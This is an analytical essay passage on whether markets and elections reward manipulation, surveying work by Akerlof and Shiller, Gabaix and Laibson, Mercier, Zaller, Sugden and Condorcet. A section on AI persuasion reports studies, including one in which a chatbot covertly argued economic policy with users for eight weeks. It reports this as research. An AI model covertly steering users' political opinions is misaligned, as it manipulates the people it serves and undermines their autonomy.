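Akerlof and Shiller think that elections reward similar behaviour. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books, describes the strategy they say politicians use to win over "phishable voters". A politician takes popular positions on the issues that voters notice and understand, and takes the donors' side on technical matters that voters don't follow. The donors' money pays for advertising that makes the politician likeable. The book's example is the 2004 campaign of Senator Charles Grassley, who chaired the committee responsible for tax law. He had a multimillion-dollar campaign fund, and his television advertisements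 showed him at home in Iowa on a tractor lawnmower. Akerlof and Shiller say they chose the campaign because it was typical.

The argument applies equally to rational voters such as Downs's, who have good reason not to study tax law. But it assumes that the advertising wins votes, and the book's figures on lobbying do not establish that. According to a review published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the book reports that corporations spent about $180 million lobbying for a law that saved them $46 billion in tax, or over $250 for each dollar spent. That return shows why they lobbied, but not how much of the saving resulted from lobbying or whether voters would have punished the politicians responsible had they known.

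The Cato reviewer adds that rival companies and charities can pay for advertisements against a politician who does favours for donors. This may help when the favour hurts an organised group, but less when it costs each taxpayer a few dollars. A post on Econlib (2015) relays a different complaint from Michael Makovi, a reader of Sunstein's review, that if buyers make poor decisions in markets, voters are just as irrational. That is a good reason to doubt that elected governments will correct markets well, but not to think that either buyers or voters are safe from exploitation.

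### Two things missing from the theory

Kling's main objection is that Akerlof and Shiller have no objective way to tell a satisfied want from a manipulated one. Their book opens with Cinnabon, a chain that sells iced cinnamon rolls in airports and malls and attracts customers with the smell. Kling replies that nobody mistakes a cinnamon roll for health food and that most people who smell one walk on. He thinks the example shows only that Akerlof and Shiller disapprove of what other people eat.

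Akerlof and Shiller do offer a test of sorts, claiming to concentrate on decisions that "no one could possibly want". But their examples are mostly outcomes, such as obesity or lying awake over bills. Nobody wants a car crash, yet people sensibly accept some risk of one whenever they drive. Similarly, weight gain over twenty years does not alone show whether someone enjoyed most of the meals and thought them worth it or regretted nearly all of them. Richard Hernandez, an economist at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, also notes in *Are you being taken for a phool?* (2016) that the book never defines a fair or wanted outcome.

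Kling also objects that the theory does not predict where exploitation will occur. If every weakness attracted a successful exploiter, it would be safest to buy nothing, yet most transactions seem to benefit both sides. He accepts that the theory fits some markets, such as mortgages, where few borrowers can work out which loan is best for them, but he wants a way to identify such markets in advance. Sunstein, who admires the book far more, similarly asks for specific biases and hypotheses that researchers can test.

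### Why an honest competitor can fail

Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson worked out a mechanism for one kind of exploitation nine years before the book appeared. In *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006), they asked why firms hide the price of extras such as printer ink and bank penalties, even when disclosing it would cost them almost nothing.

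Competition was usually expected to stop this. A firm with fair charges could advertise them, expose its rivals and take their customers. Fully rational buyers would not need the advertisement. They would infer that a hotel hiding its parking fee charges a high one, so hiding it would gain the hotel nothing. When all buyers reason like this, every firm in the model reveals its prices. This result no longer holds when enough buyers do not think about the extras at all.

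Suppose a hotel room costs 100 to supply, and that extras such as parking and telephone calls cost the hotel nothing but sell for 40. When they book, 75% of guests overlook the extras, and they end up buying them. The other 25% see the charge coming and avoid it, perhaps by taking a taxi and using their own phones, at a cost to themselves of 10 in money and trouble. The extras therefore bring in an average of 30 per guest. Hotels compete on the advertised price of the room, and they bid it down until they only break even:

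room price = 100 − 0.75 × 40 = 70

An unwary guest pays 70 + 40 = 110, while a wary one pays 70 and bears the cost of 10, for a total of 80. The hotel gains 10 on each unwary guest and loses 30 on each wary one, and since there are three unwary guests for every wary one, it breaks even.

Now an honest hotel opens, charging 100 with all extras included.

| | Hotel with hidden charges | Honest hotel |
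|---|---|---|
| Price an unwary guest compares when booking | 70 | 100 |
| What an unwary guest ends up paying | 110 | 100 |
| Full cost to a wary guest | 80 | 100 |
| Full cost to an unwary guest who has learned about the extras | 80 | 100 |

The unwary would save 10 at the honest hotel, but they compare 70 with 100 and choose a rival. The wary also choose a rival, because they know they can avoid the extras. The honest hotel could advertise to warn people about its rivals' charges. But guests who understand the warning can book the room at 70 and avoid the extras, which is still 20 cheaper than the honest hotel. The campaign would help the guests and hurt the rivals without bringing the honest hotel any business. Gabaix and Laibson call this the curse of debiasing, and it applies even if the advertising is free.

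If enough guests learned to avoid the extras, the other hotels would start losing money at 70 and would have to change their prices. Even then, the honest hotel would only be one of many charging 100 in total and breaking even, so it has no reason to pay for teaching guests when the benefits go to everybody else.

The model also specifies when hiding will fail. If a is the share of guests who overlook the extras, the room price is 100 − 40a and the full cost to the wary is 110 − 40a. That is below 100 only if a is greater than 10/40, or 25%. If just 20% overlooked the extras, the room would cost 92 and the wary would bear a full cost of 102, so the honest hotel could win them over. In general, hidden charges survive when

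share of unwary buyers × price of the extra ÷ cost of avoiding it > 1

In the example this ratio is 0.75 × 40 ÷ 10 = 3. The formula partly answers Kling's request for a prediction, since it implies that hidden charges should be common where many buyers overlook a large charge that is easy to avoid. Easy avoidance may seem to make a charge fairly harmless, but it keeps wary buyers loyal to firms that exploit everyone else. Gabaix and Laibson propose testing the prediction by calculating the ratio for different markets and checking whether hidden charges are more common where it is high.

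They also suggest identifying mistakes, without judging anyone's tastes, by checking whether buyers behave differently once they know the price. In a survey they cite, half of British bank customers reported having no idea what their own bank charged for common services. In another, only 3% of printer owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought the machine. Ignorance alone is weak evidence of a mistake, because a buyer may not care about the price. Stronger evidence comes from Agarwal and colleagues, who found that bank customers pay less in such fees the longer they hold an account. People who stop paying a charge once they discover it probably never meant to pay it. This test would not help with Mollie, who already knew she would lose.

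Hidden charges can persist even when customers learn about them, because new customers keep arriving, old ones forget, and firms invent new fees. A regulator also cannot detect the practice by looking for high profits, because the hotels in the example make none. Most of what the unwary overpay goes to the wary through cheaper rooms, and the rest is lost to the effort of avoiding the extras.

### Finding weaknesses one person at a time

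A hotel can notice that guests forget about parking, but many other weaknesses are less obvious. *Taking Behavioralism Seriously*, by the legal scholars Hanson and Kysar (1999), argues that firms can find these without a staff of psychologists. Firms try out different packages, prices and advertisements, and those that happen to find a profitable bias grow at the expense of the others. The market thus ends up full of firms that behave as if they had read the psychological research, "whether by design or not".

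Hanson and Kysar were criticising colleagues who treated biases as fixed. Some held that consumers underestimate product dangers, and others that consumers overestimate them. Hanson and Kysar think the research cannot settle this, because people have many biases that pull in different directions. They also think the question matters less than it seems, because a manufacturer gains when buyers think its product is safe, so it will look for the biases that make danger seem smaller and leave the rest alone. How buyers see a risk therefore depends partly on what sellers do, so nobody can work it out from psychology experiments alone.

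This argument explains how exploitation could spread without anyone planning it, but it is hard to test. Hanson and Kysar expect firms to exploit even biases that researchers have not discovered, and they decline to predict precisely which ones, so almost any successful advertisement could count as confirmation. They gathered evidence of actual practice in a companion article, especially from the marketing of cigarettes.

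Trial and error of this kind finds weaknesses that many people share. If a price of $9.99 works, it is because shoppers in general read it as nearer to $9 than to $10. Ryan Calo, another legal scholar, argues in *Digital Market Manipulation* (2014) that personal data lets firms go further. He describes Hanson and Kysar's idea as "nudging for profit" and explains that a company dealing with its customers through screens can record how each person responds and change the offer to suit. It can also reach people at any hour instead of waiting for them to come to the shop, so it can choose the moment when they are least able to refuse. Calo expects firms to trigger such moments as well as find them.

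Calo imagined a man with obesity who is trying not to snack and gets a text message from the nearest doughnut shop when his willpower is lowest. A real marketing study had recently advised companies to sell beauty products on Monday mornings, when women supposedly feel least attractive, and called such times "prime vulnerability moments". That timing was a guess about women in general, but a company with data on a particular woman could look for the times when she is most vulnerable.

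The evidence that firms could do this in 2014 was thin. Calo cites the retailer Target, which used purchase records to work out which customers were pregnant and apparently sent them disguised advertisements for baby products. The inference is striking, but expectant parents need baby products, and Target could know that a customer was pregnant without knowing when she could not say no. The doughnut example also draws on research that treated willpower as a store that runs down with use. When Martin Hagger and colleagues repeated one such experiment in 23 laboratories in 2016, they found an effect close to zero. But a firm does not need that theory to be true. If it can send messages at different times and record who buys, it can find out when each customer tends to give in without knowing why. David Vladeck, in a response to Calo (2014), finds the thesis powerful but thinks that other factors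 may reduce some of the risks and that regulators may already have the powers to deal with some of the worst abuses.

Personal data would not always make the unwary worse off. In Gabaix and Laibson's example, hotels lose money on wary guests but cannot identify them to turn them away. If every hotel could identify them, competition would push the room price for unwary guests down to 60, and they would pay 100 including extras, 10 less than before. A hotel with little competition would not need to cut its price and could keep the money. Price competition would not help the man in the doughnut case, because he was trying not to eat a doughnut and competition would only lower its price.

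## The argument that people are hard to persuade

The man in Calo's example already wanted a doughnut, so the shop only had to pick the right time. Getting people to believe something they doubt, or to back a party they dislike, is a different task, and several researchers think large-scale attempts at it usually fail. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier goes furthest, arguing in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are, if anything, too hard to influence.

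### How vigilance works

Mercier begins by arguing that if our ancestors had believed whatever they heard, speakers would have exploited them until listening did more harm than good, and people would have evolved to stop listening. In a 2024 interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, he gave the example of gazelles that leap on the spot when wild dogs approach. Only a fit gazelle can do this, so the dogs can rely on the signal even though it comes from an animal they want to eat. Humans rely on communication far more than other apes do, so Mercier infers that they must be good at telling reliable messages from unreliable ones.

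*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément et al., 2010), which Mercier co-wrote, compares this ability to walking down a crowded street. People stroll among strangers without fear, but they casually watch where everyone is heading and pay more attention when somebody behaves oddly.

In Mercier's account, listeners first compare a claim with what they already believe. They may still accept a claim that doesn't fit, such as a report of an elephant in the garden, if it comes with a good argument or from a trusted source. Trust depends on whether the source is likely to know the truth and whether they have a reason to hide it. A brother may be reliable on most subjects but not when he is playing poker against you and advises you to fold. In some experiments, people estimate a quantity such as the length of the Nile and then see another person's estimate. On average they move about a third of the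 way towards it, so someone who guessed 6,000 km and saw 9,000 would settle on about 7,000. When the two can talk, the better-informed person tends to have more influence.

This is roughly what the Bayesian voter does when ignoring an attack from a rival who would have attacked anyway. Mercier doesn't think people are perfect at it, but he thinks their most common mistake is to reject information they should have accepted.

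Advertisements and political speeches do badly on these tests. They come from strangers who have something to gain and little time to argue, so audiences mostly accept what fits their existing views and ignore the rest. On this view, much successful propaganda tells people what they already accept. Mercier says that fake news makes up at most 3% of what circulates on social networks, and that people with extreme views who already agree with it consume most of it. Harkness (2020), writing about Mercier's work for the website UnHerd, says that even Nazi propaganda failed to win most people over. Exhaustion doesn't make people easier to convert either. During the Korean War, captors starved and beat prisoners and made them read Mao for hours, but won almost no lasting converts.

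However, propaganda can change what people do without changing their beliefs. A voter who already dislikes immigration may read a false crime report, learn nothing new, and become angry enough to vote when they would otherwise have stayed home. Harari's argument covers actions as well as beliefs, so evidence that beliefs are hard to change answers only part of it.

### Fraud and durable false beliefs

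Many people lose their savings to bad schemes, which is puzzling if people are so vigilant. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Mercier for 80,000 Hours, raised two examples. One was day trading, in which amateurs buy and sell shares within hours or days. Wiblin had seen studies suggesting that at least 90% of these amateurs lose money. The other was multilevel marketing, in which people sell a company's products and earn commission by recruiting more sellers. Only the earliest recruits can expect a profit.

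Mercier replied that day trading is a form of gambling, and that gamblers don't need to be persuaded to gamble. He agreed that gambling machines manipulate people, but said that they act on different mental mechanisms from the ones that evaluate what other people say. This protects his theory by limiting it to persuasion. Mollie, the slot-machine player in Las Vegas, had not fallen for a false claim that vigilance could have caught, and neither have hotel guests who never think about parking charges. Mercier's account therefore doesn't answer most of the argument that competition rewards manipulation, because much commercial manipulation does not depend on persuasion.

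Mercier's reply on multilevel marketing is weaker. He suggested that many sellers enjoy the work and lose little, but admitted that he didn't know the data. These schemes spread through friends, whom people usually have good reason to trust, and Mercier accepted Wiblin's suggestion that the schemes exploit intuitions that work well elsewhere. Swindlers can also fake the signs of trustworthiness. Freethink's *Hugo Mercier says we’ve been misinformed about misinformation* points out that this is easier online, where a scammer can take on a more trustworthy identity. Mercier also notes that people who hear a claim from ten acquaintances often fail to notice that all ten got it from the same place, a weakness that anyone with a network of fake accounts can exploit.

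Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* accepts that people are discriminating but denies that deception is therefore rare or unsuccessful. Fraud supports this view, but it is poor evidence that most people can be fooled. A swindler who emails a million people and deceives one in 10,000 has 100 victims and perhaps a good income, whereas a campaign that won over the same share of voters would rarely change an election result.

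Mercier has a better answer to the objection that whole societies hold false beliefs for centuries. About a third of the world's cultures have practised bloodletting, including many that had never heard of Galen, the Roman-era physician whose authority historians often blame for its long popularity. Mercier concludes that people find it natural to treat illness by letting something bad out, and that learned theories came later to justify the practice. He explains opposition to vaccines similarly. Almost every society has a minority who oppose them, but the reasons vary by place, from fear of autism to fear of sterility. In Britain, early opponents of the smallpox vaccine, which came from cows, feared that it would turn people into cows.

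This shows that persuasion did not create the unease, but persuasion may still affect it. If the intuition is constant, it cannot explain why fewer British parents had their children vaccinated against measles after the autism scare of 1998, or why uptake later recovered. Messages that agree with an intuition seem able to turn vague reluctance into refusal.

### When mistakes cost little

An experiment by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues seemed to show that people believe what they read before checking it. Participants read statements about the meaning of words in Hopi, a Native American language, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. When distracted during the signal, they tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that the participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. When Hasson, Simmons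 and Todorov repeated the experiment in 2005 with statements whose falsehood would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared.

The reply is that vigilance depends on the stakes, so people demand more evidence when a mistake would hurt them and less when it would not. This is a problem for democracy because, for the reason Downs gave, a mistaken vote does almost no harm to the voter who casts it. The economist Bryan Caplan argues in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* that this is why people who are sensible about buying a car hold foolish views about economic policy. If he is right, they should be easier to mislead about tariffs than about cars.

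Mercier broadly agrees with Caplan but has some reservations. He says the public's view of the economy has usually followed real conditions closely, and that voters can choose well by looking at the few issues they care about, such as abortion. He also thinks dictators' mistakes do far more harm, since nothing checks them. But he concedes that unfounded fear of nuclear power plausibly helped close reactors in countries such as Germany, and that pollution from the coal plants used instead killed thousands of people. His reservations are reasonable for large, familiar questions but less reassuring on technical matters such as tax law, where Akerlof and Shiller expect politicians to serve their donors.

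Mercier also distinguishes intuitive beliefs, which guide behaviour, from reflective beliefs, which people may hold sincerely without acting on them. Someone who has seen their boss shredding evidence of a crime will probably be too frightened to talk, but people who believe that the CIA organised the attacks of 11 September 2001 say so in public, apparently without fearing that the CIA will kill them. Mercier takes this as a sign that such beliefs have little effect on daily life. The distinction is persuasive, but it works less well for voting. A belief too weak to make someone give up money or safety may still decide their vote, because voting for one candidate is no more expensive or dangerous than voting for another.

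### Receiving and accepting a message

Political scientists have a different explanation of why voters are hard to move, and it does not require them to check claims carefully. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), John Zaller argues that a message can change someone's opinion only if the person both receives it, meaning that they come across it and understand it, and then accepts it. The chance of a change is therefore a product:

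P(change) = P(receive) × P(accept, once received)

People who follow politics come across more political messages, but they are less likely to accept those from the other side. They know more about who stands for what, and people resist a message that conflicts with their leanings only if they know enough to see the conflict. A left-leaning voter who has never heard of a particular tax reform may find the case for it sensible, but one who knows that the right has wanted it for years will probably reject the same case.

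Suppose that a party advertises to voters who lean the other way, with these results:

| Voter's attention to politics | Chance of receiving | Chance of accepting, once received | Chance of changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 70% | 7% |
| Medium | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| High | 90% | 10% | 9% |

Moderately attentive voters are the most likely to change their minds. The least attentive are the easiest to convince but seldom hear the message, while the most attentive nearly always hear it and nearly always reject it.

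Opposing campaigns reduce the effect further. In *Information, Values, and Opinion*, Zaller (1991) extended the model to two competing flows of messages. If each side reaches half of the uncommitted voters and convinces half of those it reaches, the two largely cancel out. If one side reaches 50% and the other 20%, and each still convinces half of those it reaches, the first moves 25% of these voters and the second 10%. A campaign's success thus depends partly on how much more its audience hears from it than from its opponents.

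However, Zaller's attentive voters follow their own side's leaders even though they resist the other side's. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) looked at the best-informed quarter of registered voters in a 2008 American survey. Among those who did not favour higher taxes on the rich, 73% wanted to limit abortion, compared with 16% of those who did. The two questions are not logically connected, and Zaller suspects that many people take both answers from leaders they trust. A party leader may therefore strongly influence people whom an opponent's advertisements cannot persuade.

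The effect of that influence on elections is less clear. Zaller reports work by Gabriel Lenz which found that presidents can lead their supporters to adopt new positions on major issues, but that supporters give those positions little weight when choosing a candidate. Zaller also came to think that his 1992 book had neglected opinions that leaders cannot easily shape, such as hatred of taxes. In 1963 President Kennedy believed that voters would vote him out if South Vietnam fell to communism, and he acted on that belief, although polls showed no such depth of feeling.

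Zaller's model is also a reason for caution about survey experiments. He holds that people answer a survey question by averaging whatever considerations come to mind. Someone who has just read an argument for a policy will have that argument in mind, so their answer may shift even if their view a month later is unchanged.

### Attention and trust

Felix Simon, who studies AI and news at the University of Oxford, applies similar reasoning to chatbots in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026). He accepts the experiments in which AI changes people's minds, but calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He says it is difficult to get people's attention, and harder still to shift a view they already hold. Zaller's formula shows why attention matters. A message that convinces 90% of those who receive it but reaches only 2% of voters persuades 1.8% of voters, while one that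 convinces 5% and reaches 60% persuades 3%.

Cost estimates also support this argument. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, AI persuasion would cost $48 to $75 per voter persuaded, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. A computer can produce arguments for almost nothing, so a saving of only a quarter to a half suggests that reaching people remains expensive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) also accept in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that exposure can matter more than persuasiveness.

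Chatbots weaken one of Mercier's arguments. He told 80,000 Hours that real discussion, in which people can raise objections and get answers, changes minds better than books or articles, but he couldn't see how anyone would provide it on a large scale. Chatbots can, and their users have already chosen to pay attention to them. But users also choose the subject, which may limit a chatbot's influence on topics they didn't ask about. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested a chatbot that covertly argued about economic policy for eight weeks and found that it barely changed opinions, possibly for this reason.

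In a companion article, *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon also predicts that distrust will limit AI's influence, because people will discount what chatbots tell them, as they already do with politicians and news media they dislike. This part of the argument has less support. Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling messages as AI-made has not reduced their effect, and Simon acknowledges that some of the most persuasive models in an earlier study were among the least accurate. In Zaller's model, voters resist a message when they recognise that it comes from the other side, and they may find that hard to recognise when a chatbot has no party label.

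Events so far fit Simon's conclusion. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) reviewed the 2024 elections and found that the large effects many people had predicted from generative AI did not happen. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that there was still no evidence of AI persuasion outside experiments. This counts against huge effects, but a shift of one or two points would be hard to detect among the other things that affect an election.

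### The belief that other people are gullible

Sceptics also argue that fears of mass persuasion are common because people tend to think media messages influence others more than themselves, a pattern the sociologist W. Phillips Davison called the third-person effect. Altay and Acerbi (2024), in *People believe misinformation is a threat because they assume others are gullible*, surveyed 600 people in Britain and 601 in the United States. The strongest predictor of how dangerous respondents considered misinformation was how much more vulnerable to it they thought others were than themselves. Those who worried most were also more willing to share alarming stories about misinformation.

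The belief can affect policy too. *Perceived offensiveness to the self, not that to others*, a study of attitudes to censorship, describes a review of 14 earlier studies. In almost all of them, how much people thought media influenced others predicted their support for censorship more reliably than how much they thought it influenced them personally.

These findings are a reason to distrust the intuition that everyone else is easily led, but they don't show it is false. Suppose people say an advertisement would move others by 10 points and themselves by 2. If it moves the average person by 2, they have exaggerated other people's gullibility. If it moves the average person by 10, they were right about others and wrong about themselves, the complacency Harari warned of. The gap between the two answers is 8 points in both cases, so it can't show which mistake people are making.

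## Defences of markets and democracy that do not need rational actors

Mercier thinks people are good at resisting persuasion. Other writers argue that markets and elections work, or are at least worth having, even when the people in them choose badly. Most of these writers had random error in mind. Deliberate steering is a harder test of their arguments, because a manipulator wants everyone to make the same mistake.

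### Shoppers who choose at random

In *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962), the economist Gary Becker asked how much of the theory of markets would remain if buyers were not rational at all. Economists usually derive the law of demand, which says that people buy less of something as its price rises, from the assumption that buyers do the best they can with their money. Becker derived it instead from buyers' limited budgets.

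Suppose a shopper has 100 to spend on two goods and divides it at random, with every split equally likely. Spending on the first good then averages 50, which buys an average of 50 units if the good costs 1 and 25 if it costs 2. The shopper buys less at the higher price, despite ignoring prices, because the same spending buys half as much.

The different ways of dividing the money need not even be equally likely, as Peck (2006) shows in *A Quick Look at Becker’s Irrational Consumer*. If I is the budget, p the price and a the average share of the budget that goes on the good, then

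average purchases = a × I / p

which falls as p rises, whatever determines a. Becker concluded, in a line that Sundstrom (2014) quotes on an economics blog, that "households may be irrational and yet markets quite rational."

An advertiser, however, can change the average share, a. If a campaign raises it from 50% to 80%, the shopper buys 80 units at a price of 1 and 40 at a price of 2. The law of demand still holds, but the shopper buys 30 more units at the lower price than before the campaign. A seller who doubled the price from 1 to 2 and the share from 50% to 100% would still sell 50 units and take in twice the money.

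Becker meant his result to protect standard economics from the complaint that people are not rational. In *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018), a post on the blog Three-Toed Sloth, the statistician Cosma Shalizi argues that it instead undermines one branch of the subject, because if demand curves slope down whether or not people choose what they prefer, economists cannot work out from prices and quantities how well off people are. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer (2013) similarly conclude in *The economic consequences of homo economicus* that without rational buyers, economists can still claim that markets are orderly but not that they are optimal. Sundstrom also warns against taking Becker's "quite rational" to mean efficient.

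Even the orderliness of markets may need some rationality. In *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*, Langlois (2009) recalls the economist Israel Kirzner's objection that Becker's shoppers take prices as given, so somebody has to notice that a good is running out and raise its price.

### Traders who bid at random

An experiment with computer programs seemed to show that markets could keep some of their optimality without rational actors. Economists measure the gain from a trade by its surplus. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer give the example of a car whose owner would accept as little as $4,000 and whose buyer would pay up to $5,000. A sale creates a surplus of $1,000, and the price determines how they share it. A market's efficiency is the total surplus from its trades as a percentage of the maximum possible.

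The experiment grew out of a course on computerised trading that Shyam Sunder taught at Carnegie Mellon University after the stock-market crash of 1987. As Sunder (2022) recounts in *The Importance of Structural Rationality*, students first traded an imaginary good by hand, then wrote programs to trade it for them. Each buyer had a private value for the good and each seller a private cost. The students wanted to compete against a program written by their teacher, so Sunder and a colleague, Dhananjay Gode, wrote a one-line program. It offered to sell at a random price between its cost and $200, and to buy at a random price between zero and its value. It had no memory and no rule for maximising profit.

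A market of twelve copies of this program achieved about 99% of the possible surplus, almost the same as the students had. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a software error that would explain this, and found many bugs but none that changed the result. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Gode and Sunder, 1993), they concluded that an auction's efficiency comes largely from its rules, not from the traders' intelligence or motives.

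The rules favour the highest bidder. A buyer who values the good at $60 can never outbid someone who offers $61, so after many bids the good tends to go to the people who value it most. A buyer with a lower value sometimes buys first, but this happens most often when the two buyers' values are close, and then little surplus is lost.

Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, dispute this reading. Gode and Sunder described the cap on bids as a budget constraint, which a market can enforce by refusing bids from people who cannot pay. But a budget doesn't stop a buyer with $200 from paying $150 for something worth $60 to them. The program instead had a rule never to trade at a loss, which is a modest form of rationality. Programs without that rule did not achieve efficient results. Gjerstad and Shachat also deny that prices in the random markets settled down, since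 those prices varied about five times as much as in markets with human traders.

Sunder says he assumes traders have the judgement to avoid losses, so his defence holds even if people are hopeless at bargaining, provided they know what a thing is worth to them. It may also hold if they have some biases. In later simulations, Sunder and Karim Jamal found that asset markets reached the same equilibrium whether traders used Bayes's rule or rules of thumb that psychologists know to be biased. But nobody had designed those rules of thumb to make traders overpay, whereas hotels hide parking charges to make guests overpay.

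Steering can also leave measured efficiency at 100% while making the outcome worse. Suppose a second person values the car at $4,200. Selling it to the first buyer would create a surplus of $1,000, while selling it to the second would create only $200. An advertisement then persuades the second person that the car will bring them admiration, and they outbid the first buyer with an offer of $5,500. The sale creates a surplus of at least $1,500 by the new values, which makes the market perfectly efficient, but only a fifth of the possible surplus by the old ones. Gode and Sunder could measure efficiency against the right values because they had assigned those values themselves. In an ordinary market, an economist sees only the bids, which may already reflect the advertising.

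### Markets as opportunity

In *Disengaging liberalism from rationality*, the economist Robert Sugden defends markets on the ground that they let people get what they want and are willing to pay for, when they want it. He does so without claiming that markets satisfy preferences efficiently.

Sugden begins from evidence that people often have no settled preferences to satisfy. The economist Jack Knetsch gave some participants a mug and others a chocolate bar, then offered each group a swap, but 89% of those with mugs and 90% of those with chocolate kept what they had. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein treat patterns like this as blunders in *Nudge* (2008), their book on steering people towards better choices. Sugden replies that a choice can be a blunder only if there is a right answer. A ruler can show that the two lines in an optical illusion are the same length, but there is no similar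 way to check which gift a person truly prefers.

He makes the idea of opportunity precise with a theorem. The theorem assumes that markets are competitive, so each good has one price and supply equals demand, and that nobody wants a deal that is plainly worse in money terms than another on offer. Under those conditions, every group of people has the opportunity to make any exchange among themselves that they might all want.

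Suppose coffee costs $4 a bag and honey $5 a jar, and Joe and Jane think of swapping a bag for a jar. Whoever gives up the honey loses a dollar, and could instead sell the honey, buy the coffee and keep the dollar. Only swaps at market prices give neither of them this reason to refuse, and each can already make those trades in the market. The proof doesn't depend on preferences, so it also applies to people who want one thing in the morning and another at night.

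Sugden applies this to the airport Cinnabon outlet that Akerlof and Shiller had treated as a trap. He imagines being tired and bored, waiting for a delayed flight, when he smells the rolls and wants one. He doesn't mind that the firm may have placed its shop there, and let the smell out, to create that desire. Firms profit by predicting what people will want and drawing their attention to it, and he thinks non-deceptive persuasion is a normal part of life in a free society, in religion and science as much as in shops.

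This defence does not depend on where people's wants come from, so steering their tastes does not weaken it, but deceiving them about a deal does. The theorem assumes that people never accept a plainly worse deal, and the unwary hotel guest accepts one by passing over a cheaper honest hotel. Sugden's reply on persuasion also excludes deception, so it leaves much of the argument about hidden charges unanswered.

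A harder case is Mollie, the gambler in Las Vegas who played until her money was gone. At every moment she had the opportunity to get what she wanted and was willing to pay for. Sugden addresses his defence to people considering general rules before they know what they will want. Some of them might foresee ending up like Mollie and prefer a rule that kept slot machines out of their neighbourhood. Others would want the machines nearby, and the theorem does not help decide between them. It also does not cover people who want things they cannot afford.

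Sugden's defence is hard to extend to elections. If a traveller gives in to the smell of cinnamon and buys a roll, the other passengers can still walk past. But voters who give in to a campaign help choose a government for everyone, including people who resisted the campaign.

### Errors that cancel

The best-known defence of ignorant electorates relies on large numbers. Suppose that 10% of voters know which of two candidates is better, and the other 90% know nothing and vote at random. The random votes split evenly, 45 to 45, and the informed voters add 10, so the better candidate wins 55 to 45. Political scientists call this the miracle of aggregation.

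It works because the uninformed lean neither way. Suppose a television campaign makes them lean slightly towards the worse candidate. If it moves them by s percentage points, the better candidate's share becomes

10 + 0.9 × (50 − s) = 55 − 0.9s

This falls below 50 once s exceeds about 5.6. With a push of 6 points, the uninformed split 56 to 44 and the worse candidate wins 50.4 to 49.6. The campaign hasn't fooled any informed voters, and it has changed the votes of only about one in seventeen of the rest. If only 2% of the electorate is informed, a push of slightly over 1 point is enough.

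The French mathematician Condorcet formalized the underlying idea in 1785, in what is now called the jury theorem. It concerns a choice between two options, one of which is correct. If each voter is more likely than not to choose correctly, and voters' errors are independent, a majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the number of voters grows. With 10,001 voters who are each right 51% of the time, a majority is right about 98% of the time.

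The theorem also works in reverse. As *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) notes, if each voter is right less than half the time, the probability of a correct majority falls towards zero as the electorate grows. In a large electorate, a persuader who lowers each voter's chance of being right from 51% to 49% barely changes any individual, but the chance of a correct majority drops from about 98% to about 2%.

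Independence is an even more delicate assumption. A secret ballot prevents voters from copying their neighbours' votes, but it doesn't guarantee independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that voters who never meet may still have seen the same news report, and if it was misleading, they will tend to make the same mistake.

The encyclopedia describes a model in which each voter sometimes copies an opinion leader. Suppose each of the 10,001 voters has a 10% chance of copying the leader and otherwise votes as before, with a 51% chance of being right. About 56% of voters are then right when the leader is right, but only about 46% when the leader is wrong. With so many voters, either margin almost guarantees the result, so the electorate is right almost exactly as often as the leader. If the leader is right 80% of the time, the leader's influence reduces the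 electorate's accuracy from 98% to 80%, even though nine votes in ten still come from the voters' own judgement. Anyone who could deceive or bribe the leader would control the result.

Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, prefer a version of the theorem that allows for shared evidence. In a very large electorate, the chance that the majority is right approaches the chance that the evidence points the right way, plus half the chance that it points neither way. If the evidence is helpful in 70% of elections, misleading in 20% and neutral in 10%, even a hundred million voters will be right no more than 75% of the time. Adding voters improves accuracy only up to that limit, and anyone who makes misleading evidence more common lowers the limit.

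Errors that are not independent can also help. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) describes a result by Krishna Ladha that groups whose errors run in opposite directions can be more accurate together than groups whose errors are independent. Two partisan newspapers that mislead their readers in opposite ways may therefore do less harm than one newspaper that everyone trusts.

A more drastic remedy is to give competent voters more weight. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) proves that an electorate picked arbitrarily from all the mathematically possible ones will almost surely fail to meet the theorem's conditions, but that weighting votes well enough makes those conditions hold. Real electorates are not picked arbitrarily, so we can infer little from this result about how often they fail. Weighting votes unequally also sacrifices political equality, and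 whoever decided which voters were competent would become an obvious target for manipulation.

### Elections as a way to remove rulers

The jury theorem requires a correct answer for voters to find. The economist Joseph Schumpeter expected much less of them. In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), he argued that what politicians call the will of the people is "not a genuine but a manufactured will", which parties produce much as advertisers produce demand. He thought parties had the easier task, because voters rarely get to test a policy against the alternative, while smokers can taste a bad cigarette and will eventually stop buying it however well it is advertised.

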